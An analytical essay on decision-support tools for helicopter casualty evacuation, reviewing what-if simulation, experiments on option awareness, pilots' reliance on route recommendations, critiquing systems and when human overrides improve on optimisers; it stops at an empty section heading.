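To examine the escort rule that delayed Chazray Clark's helicopter, a staff could have simulated two policies on the same casualty streams. Under one, a helicopter always waits for an escort before flying to a dangerous site, while under the other it leaves alone if no escort can take off within ten minutes.

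Suppose the simulation shows that the mandatory rule delays 100 missions and that four patients die as a result. Without the rule, those 100 helicopters would fly unescorted, each carrying four crew members and a patient. If q is the extra chance of losing a helicopter because it has no escort, and nobody survives a loss, the expected number of extra deaths is 500q. The two policies lead to the same number of deaths when q is 0.8 percent. These numbers are invented, but this kind of analysis could help even if nobody knows q exactly, because intelligence officers and pilots might be able to agree that the extra risk at a particular site is well above or well below 0.8 percent. The commander would still have to decide whether to count a crew member's life and a casualty's life equally.

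To answer this question, the model has to track how many escorts are free, and the one in the Keneally thesis does not. The thesis does include a what-if about escorts, in which 60 percent of missions need one, 30 percent of those are delayed, and the delay lasts 30 minutes. This increases the average delay per mission from about seven seconds to 5.4 minutes. The optimal policy changed in only two of the ten combinations of busy and idle helicopters. This analysis made escorts slower but left the escort rule in place, so it did not test how much the rule itself matters.

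In the same analysis, some scores rose when the delays were longer. Longer delays cannot help anyone in this model, so there is probably an error in the calculation or in the reported figures. With a 60-minute standard for delivering patients, the optimal policy's score stayed at 0.191 and the closest-available policy's rose from 0.134 to 0.139. With NATO's 90-minute standard, the optimal policy's score rose by 24 percent, from 0.194 to 0.241. These figures also contradict the thesis's conclusion that longer delays lower the scores. A planner who looked only at the scores would mistake the longer delays for an improvement. Software could catch some of these errors by checking, for instance, that an optimal policy never scores better when the only change is a longer delay.

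A third scenario in the thesis, a summer of heavy fighting, shows another way to misread a what-if analysis. Requests are more frequent, injuries more serious and escort delays longer. The optimal policy's score rises from 0.191 to 1.28 because the model awards points for evacuations, and more soldiers need them. The higher score does not mean a better outcome, so planners can use total scores to compare policies under the same conditions but not to compare periods of light and heavy fighting. Because the scenario changes several assumptions at once, planners also cannot tell from it which of them raised the score.

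### Experiments with people

The clearest evidence that comparing options helps people comes from research by Mark Pfaff, Gary Klein, Jill Drury and colleagues on what they call option awareness, an understanding of how the available choices compare. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) reports one of their four studies. Participants decided how many police or fire vehicles to send to each of 40 simulated emergencies, such as fires, riots and burglaries. One group saw only a description of the emergency, while the other also saw how each possible number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes.

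The group that saw the outcomes chose the correct number 67 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the other group, which tended to send too few. The group that saw the outcomes was also much more confident, and took about as long as the other group despite having more to look at.

This is a large improvement, but the task suited the display well. Participants had to pick a number, and the screen showed the predicted result of each one. If the researchers used the same model to draw the display and define the correct answer, the experiment measured how well people could read the model's answer, not whether they would notice that the model was wrong.

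Changing the goal has produced less encouraging results. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues had 30 people supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Most participants were students, and only one had military experience. A scheduler proposed plans, which participants could accept, reject or modify. They could also drag an unassigned task into the plan to see what they would have to give up to include it, and compare the result with the current and proposed schedules.

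All participants had this what-if function. They differed in their control over the scheduler's goals, which were covering area, carrying out searches, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people had a fixed objective function, ten could prioritize one goal at a time, and ten could choose any combination. Each person completed two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the orders changed every five minutes.

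| | Fixed objective | One goal at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission performance | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average number of changes to the goals | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| People who destroyed a target when orders forbade it | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Confidence and rating of own performance | Lower | Lower | Highest |

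People who could combine goals also answered questions about the situation more accurately than the other two groups, and at some points they replied to messages faster than people with a fixed objective. So adjusting the goals did not seem to overload them, and it may have kept them more involved. But they did not get better mission results, despite their higher confidence. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

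The three violations of orders are worrying but could be a coincidence. If three of the 30 people were going to make this mistake whatever interface they had, all three would end up in the same group about 9 percent of the time. Clare and colleagues suggest that constantly switching between goals made errors more likely, which is plausible because people who could choose only one goal at a time had to keep changing it to get an acceptable plan. The restriction did help when the orders had a single main aim. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding new targets was the top priority, the group limited to one goal at a time found the most.

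Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Forest and colleagues gave people up to 15 minutes to plan a mission for several unmanned aircraft. The version that did not let users change the weights produced the best plans, as measured by target value and mission time. But participants preferred the version that gave them the most control, and trusted its plans more. They later said they had also considered other things, such as their own tolerance for risk, so their plans may have met their own criteria better despite scoring lower on the official measures. Because there were only six participants, the experiment is more useful as a warning about how to measure success than as evidence for fixed weights.

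For evacuation, these results suggest that the dispatcher's controls should not include the commander's weights. A dispatcher who changes a weight mid-shift changes priorities that the commander approved, possibly without noticing. Changing one action or reporting a closed road carries less of this risk. Planners have more time and could reasonably experiment with the weights, as long as a commander approves the final choice.

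In the trial closest to the evacuation problem, Drury and colleagues gave emergency responders a tool for borrowing fire engines, police cars and ambulances from neighbouring cities and counties. The responders worked in their real roles during a week-long simulated crisis. For every combination of vehicles, the screen showed when they would arrive and how much the loan would weaken the lenders' ability to handle later emergencies. In one example, four ways to borrow 11 fire engines had the same arrival times but very different effects on the lenders. Reserving a helicopter for the next patient involves the same concern about later emergencies, and this tool let users see that effect directly. But the trial gathered only qualitative results, so it cannot show how much the tool improved decisions.

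In 2025, Aerts, Hyun and colleagues presented a prototype dashboard for comparing long-term plans against natural disasters. In tests with 54 people, users read the plans' performance and timing with a precision of 71 to 80 percent, so a user could misread a comparison about one time in four even if the underlying model were perfect. Users liked being able to explore scenarios but needed more guidance on how to use the dashboard.

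None of these experiments tested whether people can use what-if analysis to find a better dispatching policy. They also do not show whether a busy dispatcher would ask a what-if question once a recommendation is on the screen, a question that matters for the flight-planning experiment in the next section.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to what-if analysis is that the same model produces both the recommendation and the what-if answer. If the model assumes that hospitals never fill up, every policy the user tries will benefit from unlimited beds. Running more simulations narrows the interval around the estimated difference between policies, so the answer looks more certain even though the error remains the same size.

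Some errors do cancel out. If the model gives both options in the one-helicopter example 0.3 points too many, the better option is still better. An error matters when it affects one option more than the other. Call the score for ground evacuation g and the score for reaching an urgent patient late L. At a 10 percent chance of an urgent request, holding scores g + 1 and sending scores 1 + 0.1L, so holding is better only if:

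g > L / 10

With the original values, 0.6 is greater than 0.4, so the dispatcher should hold. If only g is wrong, the recommendation stays the same as long as g is above 0.4, and if only L is wrong, it stays the same as long as L is below 6. But if g is really 0.5 and L is really 5.5, the two errors together reverse the recommendation, although neither would alone. A user who changes one assumption at a time would miss this and wrongly conclude that the recommendation was safe.

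*Discrete-Event Simulation of Contested Casualty Evacuation from the Frontlines in Ukraine* (Benhassine, Meisner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on assumptions. In its scenario, a drone strike injures eight soldiers in a trench, and they have to wait until night because of the threat from other drones. Ambulances then take them either to a nearby underground facility, which holds them for 24 hours before moving them on, or directly to a large hospital. The team simulated each strategy 30 times with bleeding under control and 30 times without.

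The underground facility led to fewer deaths only when medics could control the bleeding. Otherwise the two strategies had similar death rates. This suggests that a staff should ask about bleeding control before arguing about routes. But the team also assumed that drones would kill 5 percent of patients on the way with the cautious strategy and 30 percent with the direct one. If all eight patients travel and face this risk once, that assumption alone produces an average of 0.4 deaths with the cautious strategy and 2.4 with the direct one. The simulation cannot show that the cautious route is safer, because that was one of its inputs. It also provides an ambulance for every patient, so it cannot show the effect of a shortage.

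One reply to the objection is to compare the policies in several models. If the same policy comes out best in models built by different people with different assumptions, a mistake in any one model matters less, though the models can still share a mistake, especially when they rely on the same casualty records. Disagreement between models is often more informative. The Keneally thesis reports that the optimal policy scores about 43 percent higher than the closest-available policy in its quiet baseline scenario. The later article by Keneally and colleagues reports a gap of 0.1 percent in what appears to be the same scenario. The two may define the score differently, but a staff deciding whether to buy an optimiser would draw opposite conclusions from them and should find out why the results differ before deciding.

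Another approach is to look for conditions in which a policy fails. Drury, Klein and colleagues, in *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, simulated fires under many conditions, labelled the outcomes good, moderate or bad, and used software to find the conditions that separated them. One rule they found was that sending two or fewer fire engines always ended badly. Another was that, for a small fire, sending more than three engines from a particular station always ended well if they arrived within seven minutes. A manager who knows the second rule can check the traffic before relying on the plan. Analysts could use the same method to search for combinations of errors like the one in g and L. But they can vary only conditions that are in the model, so people still have to suggest the missing ones, such as a night with no free escort or an attack that produces 20 requests at once.

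Records of real operations are a more independent check. A staff can feed past requests into the model, apply the policy dispatchers followed at the time, and compare the predicted delivery times with the recorded ones. If the model cannot reproduce what happened under the old policy, nobody should trust its predictions about a new one. Some suitable data exist. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study that used helicopter flight logs from Iraq to estimate where casualties would occur. *Assessing the NATO Clinical Timelines in Medical Evacuation* (Meisner, Pappert and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulation on open-access data, so outsiders can check the inputs more easily.

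Even a model that passes this test may be wrong about a policy that nobody has tried. The logs do not contain flights that dispatchers never ordered, so the model has to estimate how long those would have taken. Medics may also start labelling priority patients as urgent if dispatchers hold helicopters back from priority cases. The helicopters would then go anyway, and the predicted benefit of reserving them would disappear. A staff cannot detect this by replaying old requests, because medics wrote those under the old policy. It could find out only by trying the new policy with real units, first in an exercise and then perhaps in one region, and watching whether the share of urgent requests rises.

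## How a machine recommendation changes the human's decision

A recommendation already on the screen may make a dispatcher less likely to open a what-if tool at all. It may also change which alternatives the dispatcher considers and which data they check. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from airline flight planning, where researchers gave professional pilots the same what-if functions but different amounts of advice.

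### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that the person could have recognised as wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one they could have recognised as good. Reliance is well placed when the person accepts good recommendations and rejects bad ones.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the related term "automation bias" for a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Overreliance describes a single decision, so one accepted mistake does not prove that a dispatcher has automation bias.

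Nor does the share of recommendations that a dispatcher accepts. Imagine two dispatchers who each receive 100 recommendations, 90 of them good and 10 bad:

| | First dispatcher | Second dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 78 | 72 |
| Good recommendations refused (underreliance) | 12 | 18 |
| Bad recommendations accepted (overreliance) | 2 | 8 |
| Bad recommendations refused | 8 | 2 |

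Two dispatchers may each accept 80 percent of a tool's recommendations, even if only one of them can distinguish good recommendations from bad. The other accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones, which is no better than choosing at random. A training exercise with planted errors would show which dispatcher can spot bad recommendations.

Acceptance rates from real use are ambiguous because they don't show whether people were right to reject a suggestion. During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from a route-planning program called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. Perhaps most of the other suggestions were impractical, or perhaps the dispatchers turned down many good ones. The airline was satisfied enough to license the software.

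### Thirty pilots and three versions of one tool

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the flight-planning tool, then worked through four cases while thinking aloud.

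The tool showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Pilots could put up to four routes on it and compare their fuel use, arrival times and distances. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and times.
- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
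- **Automatic:** the pilot had both of these functions, and the computer also displayed its own suggested route at the start of each case.

All three versions therefore allowed what-if analysis. A pilot could ask, for instance, how much fuel would be left after flying north of a storm instead of south.

| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: explored more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
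| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: explored both sides of the storm in detail | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 2: did not choose the faster northern side | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: explored more than one direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: explored more than one direction in detail | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Case 4: went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

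In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland towards Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of the storms, but most of those who could get a route from the computer took that route. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further from the storms than the computer's route did.

Because these pilots were sketching the route, they had to decide at one navigation point whether to turn towards the destination or continue north for another leg. To choose, they zoomed in, saw how close the turn would bring them to the storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots with a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, checked the fuel and arrival time, and saw nothing wrong.

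None of these routes was a mistake. Sketching also had a drawback, because two sketchers left the original route too late and wasted fuel. Layton and colleagues admit that they had not expected the sketchers to keep further away. When they designed the case, they too had overlooked the uncertainty of the forecast, much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

In the second case, the computer's recommendation to fly north of the storm was better. The southern route looked easier, but it had headwinds, took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Every pilot in the automatic group went north. Four pilots in the sketching group went south, and three in that group had never opened the wind map.

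In the fourth case there was no clearly right answer. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north. A third of the pilots chose the southern route to be safer. Layton and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to build their own alternatives even when the computer offers some, because people reasonably differ in how much risk they accept.

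### The poor route from Cheyenne

The third case tested brittleness, a tool's failure in situations its designers did not foresee. The researchers chose a situation they knew the software would handle badly. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, some far too high to fly over. The computer treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot allowed no turbulence or rain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. Allowing a little of both produced a better route to the west. The pilots in the automatic group saw the eastern route first.

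Four of them chose it, compared with three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe one design as causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor route as another. The ratio is correct, but it compares four people with one. If the design made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 30 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). The researchers would have needed roughly 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 10 and 40 percent.

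The differences in the first case are harder to explain by chance. Layton and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce at least as large a difference in chosen routes less than 0.4 percent of the time, and in the number of routes pilots explored less than 1.4 percent of the time. The evidence is therefore good that the designs changed what pilots looked at and chose, but only suggestive that an early recommendation led more of them into a dangerous choice.

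Before choosing a route, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored another direction in detail, more than in either other group. Several of them worked out the western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without examining the weather around it in the same way. One said in the debriefing that the western route was better than the one he had just chosen.

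These pilots used the what-if functions to test the alternative, not the recommendation. A dispatcher could easily do the same by finding one fault with sending the helicopter and then accepting the recommended "hold" without testing it. Both options need the same checks, and a screen can encourage this by showing each option's main weakness equally prominently.

### Whether "overreliance" explains anything

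The pilots who accepted the eastern route had the weather maps and the experience to recognise it as poor, so their decisions fit the definition of overreliance. But Layton and colleagues call the word too "shallow" to explain what happened. The pilots did not accept the recommendation blindly, and one sketcher chose the same route without a recommendation.

That sketcher had built the route one leg at a time, comparing only the next few legs at each point. Because he avoided a storm early on, he never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher went east around the entire storm area and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

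Layton and colleagues' explanation is that each design led pilots to ask a different question. Pilots who sketched a route asked where to go next, which drew their attention to nearby storms but could hide the overall picture. Pilots given a finished route asked whether it looked acceptable, so they focused on totals such as fuel and arrival time. On this account, telling pilots to trust the tool less, the obvious remedy for overreliance, would do little, because a more suspicious pilot looking at the same totals would still not see how close the storm was.

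They also reject the general rule that designers should automate less to keep people involved. The sketchers were fully involved, and four of them still flew into headwinds in the second case. Telling a dispatcher to work without the optimiser would prevent overreliance on it, but would also bring back the mistakes it was there to prevent.

### The repeat with airline dispatchers

Airline dispatchers reroute flights for a living, while pilots do so only occasionally, so dispatchers are a closer match to the officers who dispatch evacuation helicopters. Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, planned to test the same three designs on 30 dispatchers and 30 pilots. In the end, 27 dispatchers took part in what Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, call an identical experiment.

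Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on both groups, 57 people in all. They concluded that showing a recommendation early in a person's evaluation can significantly influence how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. If the tool is brittle in that situation, the recommendation can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

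Jenkins, Lunday and Robbins's argument for their dashboard relies on the human to catch what the model leaves out. Smith, McCoy and Layton describe a person in the loop as the usual "safety valve" for brittle software, but their results suggest that the software can make that person less likely to catch its mistakes. A recommendation is most likely to be wrong when the model lacks something important, which is also when the dispatcher most needs to look beyond the recommendation.

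Brittleness has several causes, and the evacuation models have examples of most of them. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, such as an attack that fills every hospital. They may knowingly simplify, as when they assume that escorts are plentiful. They may fail to predict how their own system will behave, as when a penalty for queueing leads a policy to refuse urgent patients. They may also make a programming error. A dispatcher who has learned the simplifications can watch for them, but nobody can list the other failures in advance.

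### When early advice is worth the risk

In the second and third cases, an automatic recommendation cut the share of pilots who missed the faster route from four in ten to none, but it may have raised the share who chose the dangerous route from one in ten to four in ten. Whether early advice is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much worse the resulting mistakes are than the ones it prevents.

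Let b be the share of situations in which the recommendation is bad, and let accepting a bad recommendation be k times as costly as missing a good option. Taking the pilots' figures at face value, early advice does more good than harm if:

0.4 × (1 − b) > 0.3 × k × b

If the two mistakes are equally harmful (k = 1), early advice is worthwhile as long as fewer than 57 percent of recommendations are bad. At k = 10 the limit falls to 12 percent, and at k = 100 it falls to 1.3 percent. Eight extra minutes in the air are much less serious than an aircraft caught between two merging storms, so k was probably large for these pilots. For a dispatcher, k varies with the decision. Sending the second-nearest helicopter to a stable patient may delay care by a few minutes, while holding back the only helicopter from a patient whom the medic has wrongly labelled as priority may be fatal.

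The figures of 0.4 and 0.3 come from ten pilots per group and one case each, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the formula shows why a tool's average accuracy is not enough to decide how to present its advice. A staff might reasonably show recommendations at once when a mistake would do little harm and delay them briefly when a mistake would be severe.

### Whether trained operators are different

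Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call a broader version of this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Textor (2020) writes in a Clemson University thesis that people benefit more from a higher degree of automation while it is reliable but suffer catastrophic consequences when it fails. A tool that recommends an action has a higher degree of automation than one that only organises the data. The 1994 results fit the pattern, since the automatic group did best in the second case and worst in the third.

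Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the effect carries over to complex real work. They ran what they regard as a proper test, with well-trained professionals in a highly realistic scenario, and cite one earlier study that also conflicts with the effect. The researchers whose meta-analyses (pooled results of many experiments) had supported the effect welcomed the test because realistic studies are still rare. They accept that the harm found in laboratories might be weaker or even absent in real settings.

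For evacuation, the disagreement is about whether a trained dispatcher in a busy operations centre would behave like laboratory volunteers. Colleagues, radio traffic and years of practice could all help the dispatcher notice a bad recommendation. The flight-planning experiment gives some reason to doubt that practice would help, because its participants were highly experienced and how much they had flown had no apparent relationship with how well they did. However, they had used the tool for only about 90 minutes, and nobody was on board the aircraft. A dispatcher who has worked with a tool for a year may have learned where it fails, or may have stopped checking its recommendations because they are nearly always right.

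### Tools that criticise a human plan

One way to avoid showing a recommendation too early is to let the person plan first and then have the software look for faults in the plan. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes such critiquing systems in a general introduction. They can work from a partial plan and with limited knowledge, so they suit open-ended problems that nobody can model completely. They also suit users who are unwilling to give up the decision.

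A program needs less knowledge to find a fault in a plan than to find the best plan. For example, a program that knows only each helicopter's range and fuel can warn that the chosen helicopter will not reach the hospital, even though it cannot choose between patients.

An early program, TraumaTIQ, shows that criticism can also work at the speed of emergency medicine. *Critiquing* (1996) describes how it evaluates a physician's plan for an injured patient and tries to intervene before a problem occurs, even when it has only part of the information. Its evaluations significantly predicted human judges' overall ratings of the cases. This is evidence that the criticisms were sensible, but it does not show that physicians who received them treated patients better.

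The flight-planning cases suggest that criticism would help in some situations but not in others. In the second case, a message that the southern route had headwinds and would take eight minutes longer might have changed the minds of sketchers who had not looked at the wind. In the third, a critic built on the same software would have treated the forecast as certain. It would have warned pilots about moderate turbulence on the western route, which was the better one, and given no warning about the eastern route. Several pilots cited that same turbulence as their reason for rejecting the western route.

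When critiquing software gives no warning, users may also take that as approval. A dispatcher who sends a helicopter and gets no warning may assume that the software checked for an escort. A short list of what the software did check, such as fuel, hospital beds and remaining cover, would make the missing escort check easier to notice.

### Support without a recommendation

Designers can also leave out the recommendation and help people evaluate the options themselves. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares the two approaches for airline pilots who may have to divert to another airport. With an ordinary recommendation, the tool suggests an airport only in an emergency, and the pilot has to work backwards from the suggestion to the reasons for it. With continuous support, the tool helps the pilot evaluate the surroundings throughout the flight and does not suggest an airport.

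In the study, continuous support helped 32 professional pilots reason forwards from the situation and think beyond the limits of the system. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, so designers may not have to choose between the two. If people already understand the situation when a recommendation arrives, they have something to compare it with.

An evacuation dashboard could do this during quiet periods by showing how long an urgent patient in each area would wait, and how much longer if a given helicopter left. When a priority request arrived, the dispatcher would already know that sending the last free helicopter would leave one province without cover. The recommendation to hold it would then confirm or contradict a judgement the dispatcher had begun to form. But somebody has to watch the display when nothing is happening, and a dispatcher who has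 just come on shift benefits little from it.

### What an explanation can and cannot correct

Giving reasons for a bad recommendation can make it more persuasive, even though reasons seem to protect against overreliance. The researchers told pilots in the automatic group that the computer had based its route on having no turbulence and no precipitation. For the eastern route in the third case, this was true according to the forecast, but it made the route sound safer than it was. Because the reason always came with the suggestion, the experiment cannot show how much each influenced the pilots.

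This result seems to conflict with the robot experiment by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, in which explanations made people much better at recognising plans that did not suit their priorities, but the two tools had different faults. The robot's planner used correct facts but weighed them by the wrong priorities, so an accurate statement of the trade-off revealed the problem. The flight planner left out the uncertainty of the forecast, which therefore could not appear in any explanation of its reasoning.

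A commander can therefore use explanations to check whether a policy reflects the right priorities. For a dispatcher who needs to catch a missing fact, a statement of what the tool did not account for is more useful. For the eastern route, that statement might have been, "This route assumes that the forecast is exactly right and passes between two severe storms." For a helicopter, it might be, "This recommendation assumes that an escort is free."

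### When to show the recommendation

Layton and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that the computer find the best route of each kind, for example one north of a storm and one south, and leave the choice to the pilot, who would have to look at the data that separate the two. They warn that people may fixate on the options shown and miss a better one. They also suggest that the software could withhold a route that passes too close to a developing problem, or attach a warning to it. For evacuation, the screen could show the best plan that sends the helicopter beside the best plan that holds it, without marking either as preferred at first.

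Designers could also have the tool ask for the person's own answer before showing the machine's. The 1994 experiment did not test this, because no group sketched a route first and then saw a recommendation. The Flyways program comes closer, since it alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route. Answering first should make people look at the data for themselves, but it takes time, and they may then defend a poor first idea. Pilots consulted about other decision aids have also objected to designs that make them stop and work out how much to trust the aid at the moment of decision.

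A dispatcher probably doesn't need to give a full plan. A brief question about something missing from the model would take less time and address the gap directly. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder followed a similar principle in designing *Weasel*, a planning aid that helps military staffs work out what an enemy might do. They concentrated its support on the parts of the task that expert analysts found difficult. A designer of an evacuation tool could likewise leave the search to the software and direct the dispatcher's attention to the radio, the escorts and the road.

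The right order depends on the time available:

| Situation | Ask first | Then show |
|---|---|---|
| A planner has an afternoon to station helicopters | Which layout would you choose, and what worries you about it? | Criticism of that layout, then the best layouts of different kinds |
| A dispatcher has two minutes for a request | Is the medic sure of the category, and are the road and the escort available? | The two best actions with the main weakness of each, then the recommendation |
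| A dispatcher has 15 seconds for a request | Nothing | The recommendation at once, with a warning if an important assumption has failed |

In the last row, the dispatcher has little chance to catch an error, so asking a question would only add delay. The staff has to protect against errors earlier, by deciding which assumptions trigger a warning.

These arrangements have not been tested on dispatchers, so their effects are still guesses. A staff could test them during training by giving one group the recommendation at once and another group the question first, with the same mix of good and faulty recommendations for both. It should count the good recommendations each group rejects as well as the faulty ones it accepts, because a design that only makes dispatchers suspicious would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

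## Whether human judgement improves on the optimiser

A dispatcher can understand a recommendation and still make things worse by refusing it. Jenkins and colleagues want a person to decide because people learn things the model does not contain, and because some criteria are hard to quantify. Both claims can be true even if the person's overrides do more harm than good. Whether overrides help overall depends on how often the tool is wrong, how often the person notices, and how often the person refuses good advice.

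### When overrides help

Here, a recommendation counts as right if no other available action was better, given everything that anyone involved knew at the time. The outcome alone does not show whether a recommendation was right, because holding back a helicopter can be the right choice even if it looks like a mistake in hindsight nine times out of ten.

Suppose that recommendations are right with probability q. The person corrects a share w of the wrong ones and spoils a share c of the right ones by choosing something worse. Overrides then improve (1 − q)w of all decisions and damage qc of them. If the average gain and the average loss are the same size, overrides help only if:

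(1 − q)w > qc, or c < w(1 − q)/q

For a person who corrects half of the tool's mistakes (w = 0.5), this gives:

| Recommendations that are right | Mistakes the person corrects, per 1,000 | Highest share of right recommendations the person can spoil before overrides do net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 21.4% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.05% |

A dispatcher who wrongly refuses one good recommendation in a hundred improves on the 90 percent tool but makes the 99 percent tool worse. As tools improve, dispatchers therefore have to be much more selective about overriding them, even if their own skill hasn't changed. If dispatchers found every mistake, the limits in the table would only double.

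The share of mistakes that people catch may also change as the tool improves. If engineers remove the calculation errors, most of the remaining mistakes will involve facts outside the model, which people are better placed to notice. But people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

If correcting a mistake gains k times as much as spoiling a good recommendation loses, the limit on c is k times higher. At k = 10, if a tool's recommendations are good 99 percent of the time, a dispatcher can spoil about 5 percent of the good ones before overrides do net harm. The right to override is therefore easiest to defend where a missed mistake would be disastrous, such as sending a crew into an ambush that is missing from the model's data.

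### What the carrier planner did not know

When something breaks on an aircraft carrier, supervisors reassign aircraft to catapults and landing slots from experience, without planning software. Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, consulted more than two dozen experienced Navy personnel and condensed their methods into nine rules of thumb. These include changing the schedule as little as possible and dealing immediately with a true emergency in the air.

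The researchers also built a planner that uses integer linear programming, a method of searching through combinations of yes-or-no decisions for the one with the best score. They tested both approaches in three simulated emergencies, running each 30 times per emergency. The rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the planner on three, with no significant difference on the other three. Most differences were small, and average mission length never differed by much more than a minute.

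The planner's solutions came within about 2 percent of the best possible score on its own model, so its search was not the problem. But the model used average arrival times for the deck crew instead of their actual positions, and it left out the small delay that follows each change in the landing order. In the most complex emergency, the planner changed almost every aircraft's place in the order, and the resulting delays cancelled out the benefit.

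This is good evidence that experienced people have knowledge that an optimiser lacks. It is weaker evidence for letting them override the optimiser. The same operator used both the rules and the planner, and no expert supervisor competed against the software. Once the researchers wrote down the rules, a non-expert could produce roughly the same plans. Ryan and colleagues suggest adding the rules to the planner as constraints or objectives.

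Overrides are most useful for knowledge that nobody has thought to write down. MIT News gives the example of a deck handler who knows that a pilot has a history of shaky landings and moves the aircraft up the schedule, leaving time for a second attempt. A planning tool could do the same with a log of past landings, but only if someone had thought to include it.

The experts were also more cautious. When one aircraft was leaking fuel, their rules moved it forward 11 places in the landing order, while the planner moved it forward one. The planner finished the operation about a minute sooner without causing more fuel shortages, and Ryan and colleagues suggest that the schedule may be more flexible than the experts assume. However, thirty runs are too few to show this, because an accident with a 5 percent chance in each operation would not occur in 30 runs about one time in five.

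### People and AI in hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

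Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a dispatcher would.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69 percent of the time. By the formula above, people must have changed at least 5.5 percent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the combination 90 percent, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro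 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Humans and AI working together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only limited human checking.

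Dispatching is a choice among fixed options, and in 2024 the losses were concentrated in such tasks. If the optimiser is better than the dispatcher at most dispatches, these results suggest that giving the dispatcher the final say on every one will lower performance. But in the review and bird tasks, the person and the machine judged the same text or picture, whereas a dispatcher who hears over the radio that a road is blocked has information the machine lacks.

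Some evidence favours dividing the work over having a person decide everything again. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show whether doing so helped.

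### Judges who overrule an algorithm

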